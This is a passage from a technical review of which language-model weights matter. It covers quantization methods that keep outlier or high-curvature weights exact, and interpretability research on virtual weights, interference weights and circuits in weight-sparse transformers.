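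This is compatible with the BERT result, where deleting small singular values after fine-tuning did serious harm, because a component can be small in the update and large in the matrix, or the reverse. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1, and fine-tuning raises the second to 0.15 without changing the first. The update then has only one component, of size 0.05. Keeping the update's largest component therefore preserves everything the model learned in fine-tuning, while deleting the smallest singular value of the fine-tuned matrix removes all of it.

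## Rounding most weights and keeping a few exact

Quantization, which stores weights at low precision, is a milder test than deletion because each weight keeps roughly its original value, even though nearly every weight in the matrix changes. Many quantization methods keep a small set of weights exact. Comparing different choices of that set shows which weights need precise values and how much precision the others need.

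### How one outlier spoils its neighbours

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, divides a matrix into blocks and places $2^b$ evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest weight in each block, where $b$ is the number of bits per weight. It then moves every weight to the nearest level. The step between levels is

$$\Delta=\frac{\max(w)-\min(w)}{2^b-1},$$

so no weight moves by more than $\Delta/2$.

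The table shows seven weights from an invented block of eight, rounded to 4 bits. Only the eighth weight differs between the two cases.

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | −0.030 | −0.017 | −0.009 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Eighth weight 0.030, step 0.004 | −0.030 | −0.018 | −0.010 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| Eighth weight 0.870, step 0.060 | −0.030 | −0.030 | −0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

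When the eighth weight in a block is ordinary, the squared rounding errors of the other seven add up to 0.2% of their mass. When the eighth weight is an outlier, those errors add up to 71%, which is nearly as bad as deleting all seven. The outlier has no rounding error, because the largest weight in a block always falls on a rounding level.

An engineer might exempt a large weight from rounding because the model needs its exact value, or because including it would make the rounding of neighbouring weights less precise. If exempting the weight helps, that alone doesn't show which reason applies.

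Smaller blocks limit how many neighbours one outlier can affect, but each block must store its own scale. *Improving Block-Wise LLM Quantization by 4-bit Block-Wise Optimal Float (BOF4)* (2025) stores outliers separately so that blocks can be larger. It defines outliers only by their size relative to their block, so the method protects their neighbours whether or not the outliers matter to the model.

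Yu and colleagues rounded weights and activations to 8 bits, but replaced the massive activation with the median before rounding and restored its exact value afterwards. This lowered the perplexity of OLMo-7B from 8.70 with ordinary rounding to 7.80, compared with 7.51 for the unrounded model. Ordinary rounding already represents the largest value accurately, so nearly all of the gain must have come from rounding the other activations more accurately. In Mistral-7B, perplexity fell by only 0.01.

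Both reasons can apply to the same weight. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) examined a compression method that reproduced the super weight of Llama-2-7B but added small errors to near-zero weights in the same column. Those weights multiply the same huge hidden value as the super weight, which amplified the errors. The errors in this column caused 0.020 of the 0.067 increase in loss.

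The paper also found the published super weights of three Llama models without running the models, by looking for columns whose largest weight is at least 1,000 times the median. A weight's size relative to its column can therefore help identify it as critical, even though searches by absolute size failed.

### Keeping the super weight and clipping the rest

Yu and colleagues developed a version of round-to-nearest for weights that treats the super weight differently from other outliers:

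1. Find the super weight from its activation spike.
2. Clip every weight beyond a chosen number of standard deviations to that limit, including the super weight.
3. Round the clipped weights to 4 bits.
4. Put the super weight back at its original value.

They chose the clipping limit that gave the smallest reconstruction error on 500 text samples. Accuracy fell as the blocks grew, but less with their method than with plain rounding. They show this comparison only as a plot. In the text they describe "much greater robustness", but in the caption they claim only that block sizes can scale "slightly more gracefully".

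It does print average accuracies for round-to-nearest at two block sizes, from a related test:

| Model | Unrounded | Blocks of 8 × 8 | Blocks of 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 70.12% | 69.59% | 66.19% |
| Llama-13B | 72.39% | 72.09% | 71.86% |
| Llama-30B | 75.27% | 74.93% | 73.88% |

The clipping result suggests that the model doesn't depend on the exact values of the other large weights. If it did, clipping them should have done more harm than the finer rounding steps did good. This agrees with the small effect of deleting 7,000 of them from Llama-7B, but clipping is much gentler than deletion. A weight at ten standard deviations that the method clips to five keeps its sign and half its size. The experiment also combined clipping with restoring the super weight, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

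Clipping is also used during training. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) caps outliers before rounding to 4 bits, to leave more precision for most values.

### Curvature and the cost of rounding

To estimate how much rounding a weight will hurt the model, suppose rounding changes weight $w_i$ by $\delta_i$. Expanding the loss around the trained value gives

$$L(w_i+\delta_i)-L(w_i)\approx g_i\,\delta_i+\tfrac12 H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2,$$

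where $g_i$ is the gradient and $H_{ii}$ the curvature. As in the estimate for deletions, the gradient term is close to zero in a trained model, so the increase in loss is about half the curvature times the squared change.

For a deletion, $\delta_i=-w_i$, so the estimate is $\tfrac12H_{ii}w_i^2$ and size matters directly. Rounding moves large and small weights in a block by similar amounts, so only the curvature separates them. The two tests can therefore rank the same weights in opposite orders, as in this invented example:

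| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 1 | 100 |
| Loss increase if rounding moves it by 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Loss increase if deleted | 0.125 | 0.02 |

Deleting A does six times as much harm as deleting B, but rounding B does a hundred times as much harm as rounding A.

Calculating the curvature exactly takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually use the average squared gradient instead, which estimates the Fisher information. The two are equal only if the model's predicted probabilities match the data. The formula also treats each weight separately, although errors in different weights can cancel when their inputs are correlated.

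Dettmers, Svirschevski and colleagues (2023), in *SpQR*, account for this by letting the other weights adjust. Their score is the smallest error in the layer's output that remains after the best adjustment:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\big(w_{ij}-\mathrm{round}(w_{ij})\big)^2}{2\,\big[(XX^\top)^{-1}\big]_{jj}},$$

where $X$ holds the layer's inputs for a sample of text. If other inputs carry nearly the same signal as input $j$, the denominator is large and the score is low.

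### Cherry parameters

A few weights appear to have much higher curvature than the rest. Cui and Wang (2024), in *Cherry on Top*, sampled 4,096 weights from a matrix in LLaMA2-7B and estimated each one's curvature from squared gradients. The estimate was below 0.1 for 99% of the weights but between 5 and 30 for a few, which they call "cherry" parameters. They found similar patterns in Mistral, Gemma and Vicuna.

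The choice of text only moderately affected which weights were selected. When the top 1/256 of LLaMA2-7B's weights were selected using different samples of WikiText-2, the selections overlapped by 84%. The overlap between WikiText-2 and C4 was 68%, compared with 0.4% expected by chance.

The abstract of *Cherry on Top* (NeurIPS 2024) describes the impact of the vast majority of weights as minimal. Each of these weights has little impact on its own, but their combined impact may not be negligible. If 1% of the weights have curvatures between 5 and 30, they add 0.05 to 0.30 to the average curvature of the matrix. The other 99% could add up to 0.10, but probably add much less.

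Cui and Wang then rounded LLaMA2 models to 3 bits, keeping 1/256 of the weights at 16 bits. They trained the exact and rounded weights together so both could adapt. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2 with blocks of 128 weights.

| Weights kept exact | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.47 | 4.88 |
| None | 6.90 | 5.63 |
| Chosen by weight size | 6.58 | 5.37 |
| Chosen by activation size | 6.03 | 5.27 |
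| Chosen by curvature | 5.93 | 5.26 |

In the 7B model, choosing which weights to protect by curvature removed about two thirds of the increase in perplexity from rounding, while choosing them by size removed less than a quarter. The small advantage of curvature over activation size may be noise. Halving the block size raised the perplexity of the model with no protected weights from 6.90 to 7.13, although it should have lowered it.

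Cui and Wang protected whole columns of weights rather than individual cherries. They averaged the curvature over each column and kept the columns with the highest averages, for example 16 of 4,096. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the weights on certain inputs need precision, which is also the idea behind Wanda's score.

### Storing a sparse set apart

Kim, Hooper and colleagues (2023), in *SqueezeLLM*, select individual weights instead. They split each matrix into

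$$W=D+S,$$

where $D$ is a dense matrix at 3 or 4 bits and $S$ is a sparse matrix that stores a few weights at 16 bits, along with their positions. In their main version, $S$ contains the 0.05% of weights with the highest estimated curvature and another 0.4% that are outliers in size. In LLaMA-7B, about 99.9% of the weights lie within a tenth of the full range, so removing the outliers makes the steps for the rest much finer.

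They also place the rounding levels unevenly. For each row at 3 bits, the method chooses eight levels that minimise

$$\sum_i F_{ii}\,\big(w_i-Q(w_i)\big)^2,$$

where $F_{ii}$ is the average squared gradient and $Q(w_i)$ the nearest level. Levels therefore move towards sensitive weights. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2 at 3 bits, compared with 5.47 for the unrounded model.

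| Weights kept exact | Evenly spaced levels | Levels placed by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 | 6.18 |
| 0.05% | 27.38 | 6.05 |
| 0.45% | 26.58 | 5.96 |
| 4.5% | 23.58 | 5.73 |

With evenly spaced levels, keeping the first 0.05% of weights (more than three million) exact made by far the largest difference. Yu and colleagues found that this set always included the super weights, so a handful of weights might account for much of the gain. Keeping only the super weights exact would show whether they do.

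The last row shows that the rounded weights matter too. Even with 4.5% of the weights kept exact, rounding the other 95.5% to evenly spaced levels raised perplexity more than fourfold. Rounding to better-placed levels with the same number of bits did little harm.

Another comparison, on LLaMA-7B, suggests that once a few weights are kept exact, the rest are fairly similar in importance. Ignoring the weights' sensitivity when placing the rounding levels gave a perplexity of 18.08 on C4, compared with 7.75 when sensitivity was taken into account. With 0.45% of the weights kept exact, ignoring sensitivity raised perplexity only from 7.56 to 7.61.

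Dettmers and colleagues found that in some cases 1% of the weights caused over 75% of the rounding error, about 300 times as much per weight as the other 99%. The sensitive weights in the MLP tended to be isolated, while those in attention often came in small groups.

Their method, SpQR, uses the score above to find the sensitive weights, which it stores at 16 bits and leaves out when calculating the rounding scales. With SpQR at an average of 4.63 bits per weight, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.73, compared with 5.68 unrounded and 6.43 with 4-bit round-to-nearest. In LLaMA-65B, choosing individual weights to store at 16 bits worked better than choosing whole rows or columns.

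SpQR adjusts the stored values to offset errors from weights it has already rounded, so they can differ from the originals. It selects some weights mainly because they are useful for these corrections, so its selection can't serve as a list of weights whose original values the model needs.

*LegoLM* (2026) reports an extreme case of rounding weights to eight shared levels. Rounding every weight raised perplexity by 261,205%, but keeping the 1% of weights farthest from any level exact reduced the increase to 14.24%. The paper calls these weights "unambiguously critical". However, they were all kept exact at once, so the comparison can't show whether thousands of them had to be exact or only one.

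Newer methods still use the same kind of storage. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) keeps weights exact if they are more than about 2.7 standard deviations from zero within a block of 16. This selects about 0.3% of the weights, and each takes 32 bits to store. Weights of that size are common even in a Gaussian matrix, so most are probably kept exact to reduce the rounding error in the rest of their block.

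### Weight-adjusted gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, combine a weight's size with its gradient. Multiplying a weight by $1+\epsilon$ changes it by $\epsilon w_i$, so for small $\epsilon$ the loss changes by about $\epsilon w_i g_i$. Their score, WAG, is

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i=-w_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}.$$

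The average gradient over the training data is close to zero, but the gradient on a particular task need not be.

Researchers deleted the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring weights in three models, then tested the models on programming, mathematics and common sense. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought scores on most tests close to zero. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by value or gradient alone did much less harm.

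The formula doesn't fully explain this result. Deleting a weight means setting $\epsilon=-1$, for which the predicted change in loss equals the score. Deleting weights with strongly negative scores also caused a collapse, although the formula predicts that it should lower the loss. A deletion is evidently too large a change for a first-order estimate, but the score can still be used to find weights that the model depends on.

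Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas the known super weights are mostly in early ones. Models may therefore have critical weights that a search for early activation spikes would miss. But the experiments deleted hundreds or thousands of weights together, so they don't show that any single weight is critical on its own.

### Protection by size and by sensitivity

Datta and colleagues also tested WAG for choosing which groups of weights to keep at 16 bits while rounding the rest to 4. The table gives the average share of programming problems solved across two test sets, with 5% or 10% of the groups kept at 16 bits.

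| Groups chosen by | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 29.22% | 52.29% |
| Weight size | 29.67% | 52.69% |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon score (curvature) | 34.76% | 52.44% |
| WAG | 35.21% | 53.25% |
| Curvature and WAG together | 36.13% | 53.61% |

In LLaMA-3.2-3B, using size to choose which weights to keep exact was hardly better than choosing at random, while using scores based on gradients or curvature gained about five points. The differences in Gemma-3-12B, and between curvature and WAG in both models, are too small to rank the methods reliably, since many individual results have standard errors of one to two points.

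Weight size helps somewhat in choosing which layers should get extra bits. *FAMPWQ* (2026) reports that, at an average of 3.5 bits, perplexity rose by 1.19 when the extra bits went to random layers, by 0.85 when they went to layers with large weights, and by 0.42 when they went to layers chosen using squared gradients.

*Minimizing the Hidden Cost of Scales* (2026) found that, at very low precision, magnitude identified the weights to protect more reliably than a curvature score did. This could be because keeping a large weight exact also allows finer rounding steps for every other weight in its block, while the formula $\tfrac12H_{ii}\delta_i^2$ includes only the harm from rounding the weight itself.

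*ScaleBITS* (2026) points out that most methods measure sensitivity once, in the unrounded model, even though rounding some weights changes how much the others matter.

Whether a model has a small group of highly sensitive weights can also depend on its training. *pQuant* (2026) found such a group in an ordinary model but no pronounced differences in sensitivity in BitNet-3B, which has 1-bit weights. This suggests that a model can work without a sensitive minority. But the comparison rests on heat maps of sensitivity, and 1-bit weights all have the same magnitude, which removes one source of variation.

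### Why rounding is not deletion

Rounding a model's small weights harms it far less than deleting them. Kim and colleagues found that rounding every weight in LLaMA-7B to 4 bits with plain round-to-nearest raised perplexity from 5.68 to 6.29. Sun and colleagues found that deleting only the smallest half of the model's weights tripled its perplexity.

The size of the errors explains part of the difference. Under the Gaussian baseline, deleting the smallest half of the weights creates an error of 7.1% of the mass. Rounding those same weights to the best eight levels for a Gaussian creates an error of about 1.2%, and every weight keeps its sign.

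Rounding errors can also partly cancel. Suppose 10,000 weights of about 0.01 each multiply an input of 1, so that together they contribute about 100 to the output. If rounding moves each weight by 0.003 in a random direction, the total error is typically about 0.3, whereas deleting the weights removes the whole 100. The model can therefore depend on the group even though each weight matters little on its own and needs very little precision. Real rounding errors are not always random in direction, so they can add up to more than 0.3.

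Rounding deletes the smallest weights when zero is one of the levels. In a Gaussian row of 4,096 weights, 4-bit round-to-nearest would set nearly a fifth of them to zero. Those weights hold only about 0.4% of the mass, so a model that tolerates losing them might not tolerate losing the other small weights, which rounding approximately preserves.

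## Whether a model can be understood from its large weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations a trained network performs. Billions of weights are too many to read, so reading only the large ones would save a great deal of work. Deletion and rounding experiments don't show whether the large weights are enough to understand a model, because they only measure how well it performs. For example, Llama-7B's super weight is essential, but it seems mainly to help produce a constant, so knowing about it explains little of what the model writes.

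### Matrix entries and virtual weights

The single coordinate of the residual stream that a down-projection entry feeds usually means nothing by itself, and later layers read all the coordinates together. To find how strongly one neuron affects another in a later layer, an interpreter multiplies what the first writes by what the second reads, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products:

$$v=\sum_i r_i\,d_i .$$

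Here $d$ is the first neuron's column of the down projection, and $r$ is the second neuron's row of a gate or up projection. The sum $v$ is a virtual weight, which leaves out normalisation and any indirect effects through intervening layers. Researchers often compute virtual weights between features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction that represents something recognisable, such as Chinese text, whereas a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things.

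Many small entries can together produce a large virtual weight, and a large entry may contribute little to one. Suppose $d$ and $r$ each have 4,096 entries, all 0.02 in magnitude. If their signs are unrelated, the virtual weight is typically about 0.026 in magnitude, but if the signs all agree, it is 1.64. Enlarging one entry of $d$ to 0.5, 25 times its original magnitude, changes the virtual weight by about 0.01. When the signs agree, an interpreter who kept only that large entry would therefore miss almost all of the virtual weight.

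Anthropic's studies of interference measured virtual weights, while the experiments on weight-sparse transformers dealt with matrix entries.

### Large connections that do nothing useful

Suppose a model has to carry five features through a vector with only two coordinates and copy each feature to its own output. Ideally, each feature would have a connection of 1 to its own output and 0 to the others. But two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions. The model can instead space the five features evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. Each virtual weight is then the cosine of the angle between two features:

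$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0.31&1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81\\-0.81&0.31&1&0.31&-0.81\\-0.81&-0.81&0.31&1&0.31\\0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The task needs only the five 1s. The other 20 entries are interference weights, which exist only because there are fewer dimensions than features. They account for 60% of the sum of squares.

Training can leave connections between different features in place if those features are rarely active together. Suppose each output subtracts 0.31 and then sets negative results to zero. When only feature 1 is active, output 1 is 0.69 and the others are zero, so the connections of −0.81 have no effect. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, outputs 1 and 3 are zero, and output 2 is 0.31 even though feature 2 is inactive.

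Size doesn't reliably separate useful weights from useless ones. If the task required feature 1 at only half strength, the model could halve the first row. The useful weight in that row would then be 0.5, smaller in magnitude than eight useless weights of −0.81 in the other rows.

The problem gets worse with more features. For $n$ features of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the diagonal of $U$ sums to $n$ and $U$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least $n^2/d$. The useful entries contribute $n$ to that total, so interference makes up at least $1-d/n$ of it. This minimum is 60% for five features in two dimensions and 80% for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

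Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained small models of this kind. When they trained two copies from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. They also built a model with 128 features in 16 dimensions and useful connections of varying strength. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as Anthropic had earlier seen in a real language model. They describe their results as very preliminary.

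It also defines interference in two ways. The first compares each virtual weight with the value it would have if the features had enough dimensions, and the second measures how the loss changes when that weight alone is deleted. Only the second can be applied directly to a trained language model, because nobody knows the model's ideal weights.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a wider substitute trained to imitate the MLP using more interpretable features, and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the number of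 actual weights in the model.

They scored these virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much deleting a weight would change the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

The vector $a$ lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and $p$ holds the model's probabilities for those tokens. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. For a weight $w$ that feeds the score of a single token $j$, it becomes

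$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source. Like the estimate for deleting a matrix entry, this multiplies the squared weight by the size of its input and the sensitivity of its output.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when that weight is deleted. It is positive if the weight improves the model's predictions and negative if the weight makes them worse.

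A smaller weight can be more effective than a larger one. Suppose, for example, that the current token has a weight of 3 to a next token with a probability of 0.1%, and a weight of 2 to one with a probability of 20%. Each time the current token occurs, the larger weight contributes about 0.0045 to effectiveness and the smaller one 0.32, about 70 times as much.

For example, the model's largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The harm is small because other parts of the model counteract the weight. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

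### How well size predicts either measure

For the direct weights from "IN", Turner and colleagues found only a weak relationship between size and helpfulness. The median weight is about a third as large as the largest, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times lower than the maximum. Squaring the difference in size would explain only a factor of nine. All these weights have the same source, so most of the remaining difference must come from how plausible the target tokens are.

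For some features, size is a better guide to which weights help. The largest virtual weights from a feature for Chinese text point to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But the largest weights from a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages point to tokens in Arabic script, and these are ineffective or harmful.

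Large weights can also cancel each other out. One feature is active mainly at line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. A second path through attention supplies almost exactly the opposite input, so the two add up to nearly a constant. Someone who read only the largest weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

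Effectiveness is a better guide to helpfulness, though not a perfect one. In a sample of 1,111 weights from the whole model, the most effective ones were all helpful, while helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness. Turner and colleagues then deleted virtual weights from the least effective upwards:

| Virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss per token |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
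| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Deleting the smallest virtual weights instead did more damage at every level. An interpreter can therefore ignore most of the virtual weights in this model, but has to choose them by their effect, which requires running the model on a great deal of text. (The researchers used 537 million tokens.)

Even then, too many weights remain. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, although many of these values were too close to zero for their sign to be certain. An estimated 2.43% of the virtual weights provided 90% of the total helpfulness, but that would still be about eight million virtual weights, nearly three times the number of weights in the original model. Turner and colleagues conclude that looking for better features is more promising than looking for a better score.

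This is the best evidence on whether large virtual weights can be trusted, because it measures their effect on the loss in a trained language model. But the model is tiny, and its features depend partly on the transcoder. The "IN" example avoids the dependence on the transcoder because it connects one token directly to another.

### Training with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model with most of its weights forced to zero. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer entries, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The zeroed entries still received gradients, so an entry could return if a later step made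 it large enough.

They then looked for circuits, which are small parts of a model that can perform a task without the rest. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a search removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the task loss below a target. The nodes were neurons, attention channels, and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Removing a node meant replacing its value with its average over the training text. At equal task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well.

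The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to predict the closing mark. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine it uses, so someone could plausibly trace it without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are harder to isolate. The main channels of one that counts nested brackets have 283 connections.

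*the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a later post about this work, argues that weight sparsity is a straightforward way to be sure that a model has no interference weights. This is true only if the model's neurons and residual channels are the features. Gao and colleagues report that some nodes still mix several concepts, especially in circuits for more complex tasks.

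Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping their circuits interpretable.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model performs it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and the advantage was smaller and less consistent on the third. Drori measured circuit size by counting nodes, a stricter test than counting connections because a dense model has nearly every possible connection between nodes.

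Drori then found four signs that the search can produce a circuit the model doesn't use:

- It found a circuit for a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods", the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".
- In the full model, one attention head looked back strongly at the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token and succeeded only because its remaining nodes were nearly silent everywhere except at names.
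- Some nodes changed their function. One node distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.
- Some circuits failed on slightly different sentences. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found only this wrong rule. When both names had the same gender, those circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun, whereas the full model gave the right one an average probability of 81%.

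Normalisation may be part of the cause. Removing nodes shrinks the vector, and normalisation then enlarges what is left, so a few weak contributions can become decisive. Holding the normalisation at its original scale made the circuits larger, but improved their behaviour on the changed sentences in only one of two models.

The objection is about the search for circuits, and Drori says it doesn't count against sparse training itself. It also applies less directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, but later acknowledged that averages might have been more faithful. One commenter, who had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, still accepted the evidence that nodes change their behaviour.

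Another commenter had seen similar problems elsewhere and thought they arose because a search with enough nodes to choose from can find a set whose removal has effects that cancel out. The commenter suggested letting an adversary decide which of the unwanted nodes to remove, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case.

The bracket circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so it should fail when a list becomes very long. Gao and colleagues found that the unpruned model also fails this way, as do dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected error is good evidence that this circuit is close to what the model does, but it isn't evidence about the circuits for other tasks.

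### Describing one weight at a time

Deleting a single weight avoids most of this problem, because the rest of the model stays intact. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description can state when a weight matters.

The researchers deleted one nonzero MLP weight and measured how much the model's prediction changed at every token of a text. They then gave a language model the passages that accounted for 90% of the total change, and it generated 100 short programs, each meant to recognise the tokens where the weight matters. To score a program, they put the weight back only at the tokens the program picked out, and then only at the other tokens.

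Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the tokens the description selects leaves a rise of 0.0001, that recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only at the other tokens leaves a rise of 0.0008, that recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and $1-0.2$, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and selects no more than half of the tokens. Selecting half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

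The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights with a successful description. The last column counts only weights whose average score over ten new samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from OpenAI | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
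| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The contrast between sparse and dense models is clearest on the strictest test. Drori's two models have the same architecture, so design is unlikely to explain the difference between them. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier conference abstract, gave 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results for one new sample. The abstract of the latest version gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns.

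One weight in the code model matters almost exclusively at the words "import" and "from". Another neuron in that model responds to numbers, and some of its nine nonzero inputs respond separately to one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the percentages by up to 30 points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. The programs look only at nearby tokens, so they can't express a condition such as "this phrase refers to a person". They also describe when a weight matters but not what it does.

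The study also does not show that large weights are the readable ones, because it grouped weights by the effect of deleting them, not by size. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had reliable descriptions. Few or none of the weights sampled from the dense models had effects that large. A random sample would almost certainly miss a super weight, so the result applies to ordinary weights.

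Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models are explained if one counts the zeros, which do nothing. This is true but not very informative, because setting 99% of any model's weights to zero would "explain" 99% of them even if the model no longer worked.

### Why deleting small weights afterwards is different

Deleting a dense model's small weights after training can't make it readable in the same way. Suppose a model stores two features in two coordinates, along the directions $(0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. A neuron that reads the first feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.6. Its response is 1 to the first feature and $-0.48+0.48=0$ to the second.

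Deleting the smaller weight changes these responses to 0.64 and −0.48. The neuron has fewer connections but now responds to both features, so the deletion has created interference. A model that could use only one weight during training could learn to store the first feature in the first coordinate and read it with a weight of 1. Sparse training lets the features and weights adapt to each other, whereas deleting a weight after training leaves the features unchanged.

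In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, only eight of which could be active at a time. These neurons were much easier to interpret than those of a dense model. When the researchers trained a dense MLP to imitate one of these layers, each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 of the original neurons, and its weights reflected that mixture. A weight in the dense MLP may be small because it matters to none of those functions, or because large contributions to it cancel.

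The most direct test of deletion after training is *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026), which used Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of the weights from an image-classifying vision transformer and then retrained it. The remaining connections divided more clearly into separate groups of neurons. But the circuits behind the model's decisions, which had averaged 15.0% of the nodes, grew by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. Plain magnitude pruning enlarged them by 2.12 points. The pruned circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

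Zhang reduced two of the problems that Drori found, by limiting how much normalisation could enlarge the remaining nodes and by comparing circuits that matched their own models equally well. Zhang's result is therefore fairly good evidence that pruning a trained model doesn't simplify its computation, but it may not fully apply to language models, and 90% sparsity is far below the 99.9% in the sparsest OpenAI models. Faumi found that deleting low-magnitude neurons in GPT-2 even made part of a known circuit favour the wrong answer.

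Gao and colleagues also used sparse models in a different way to understand dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two models' activations. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The two models evidently represent some of the same information, but this doesn't yet show that they compute it in the same way.
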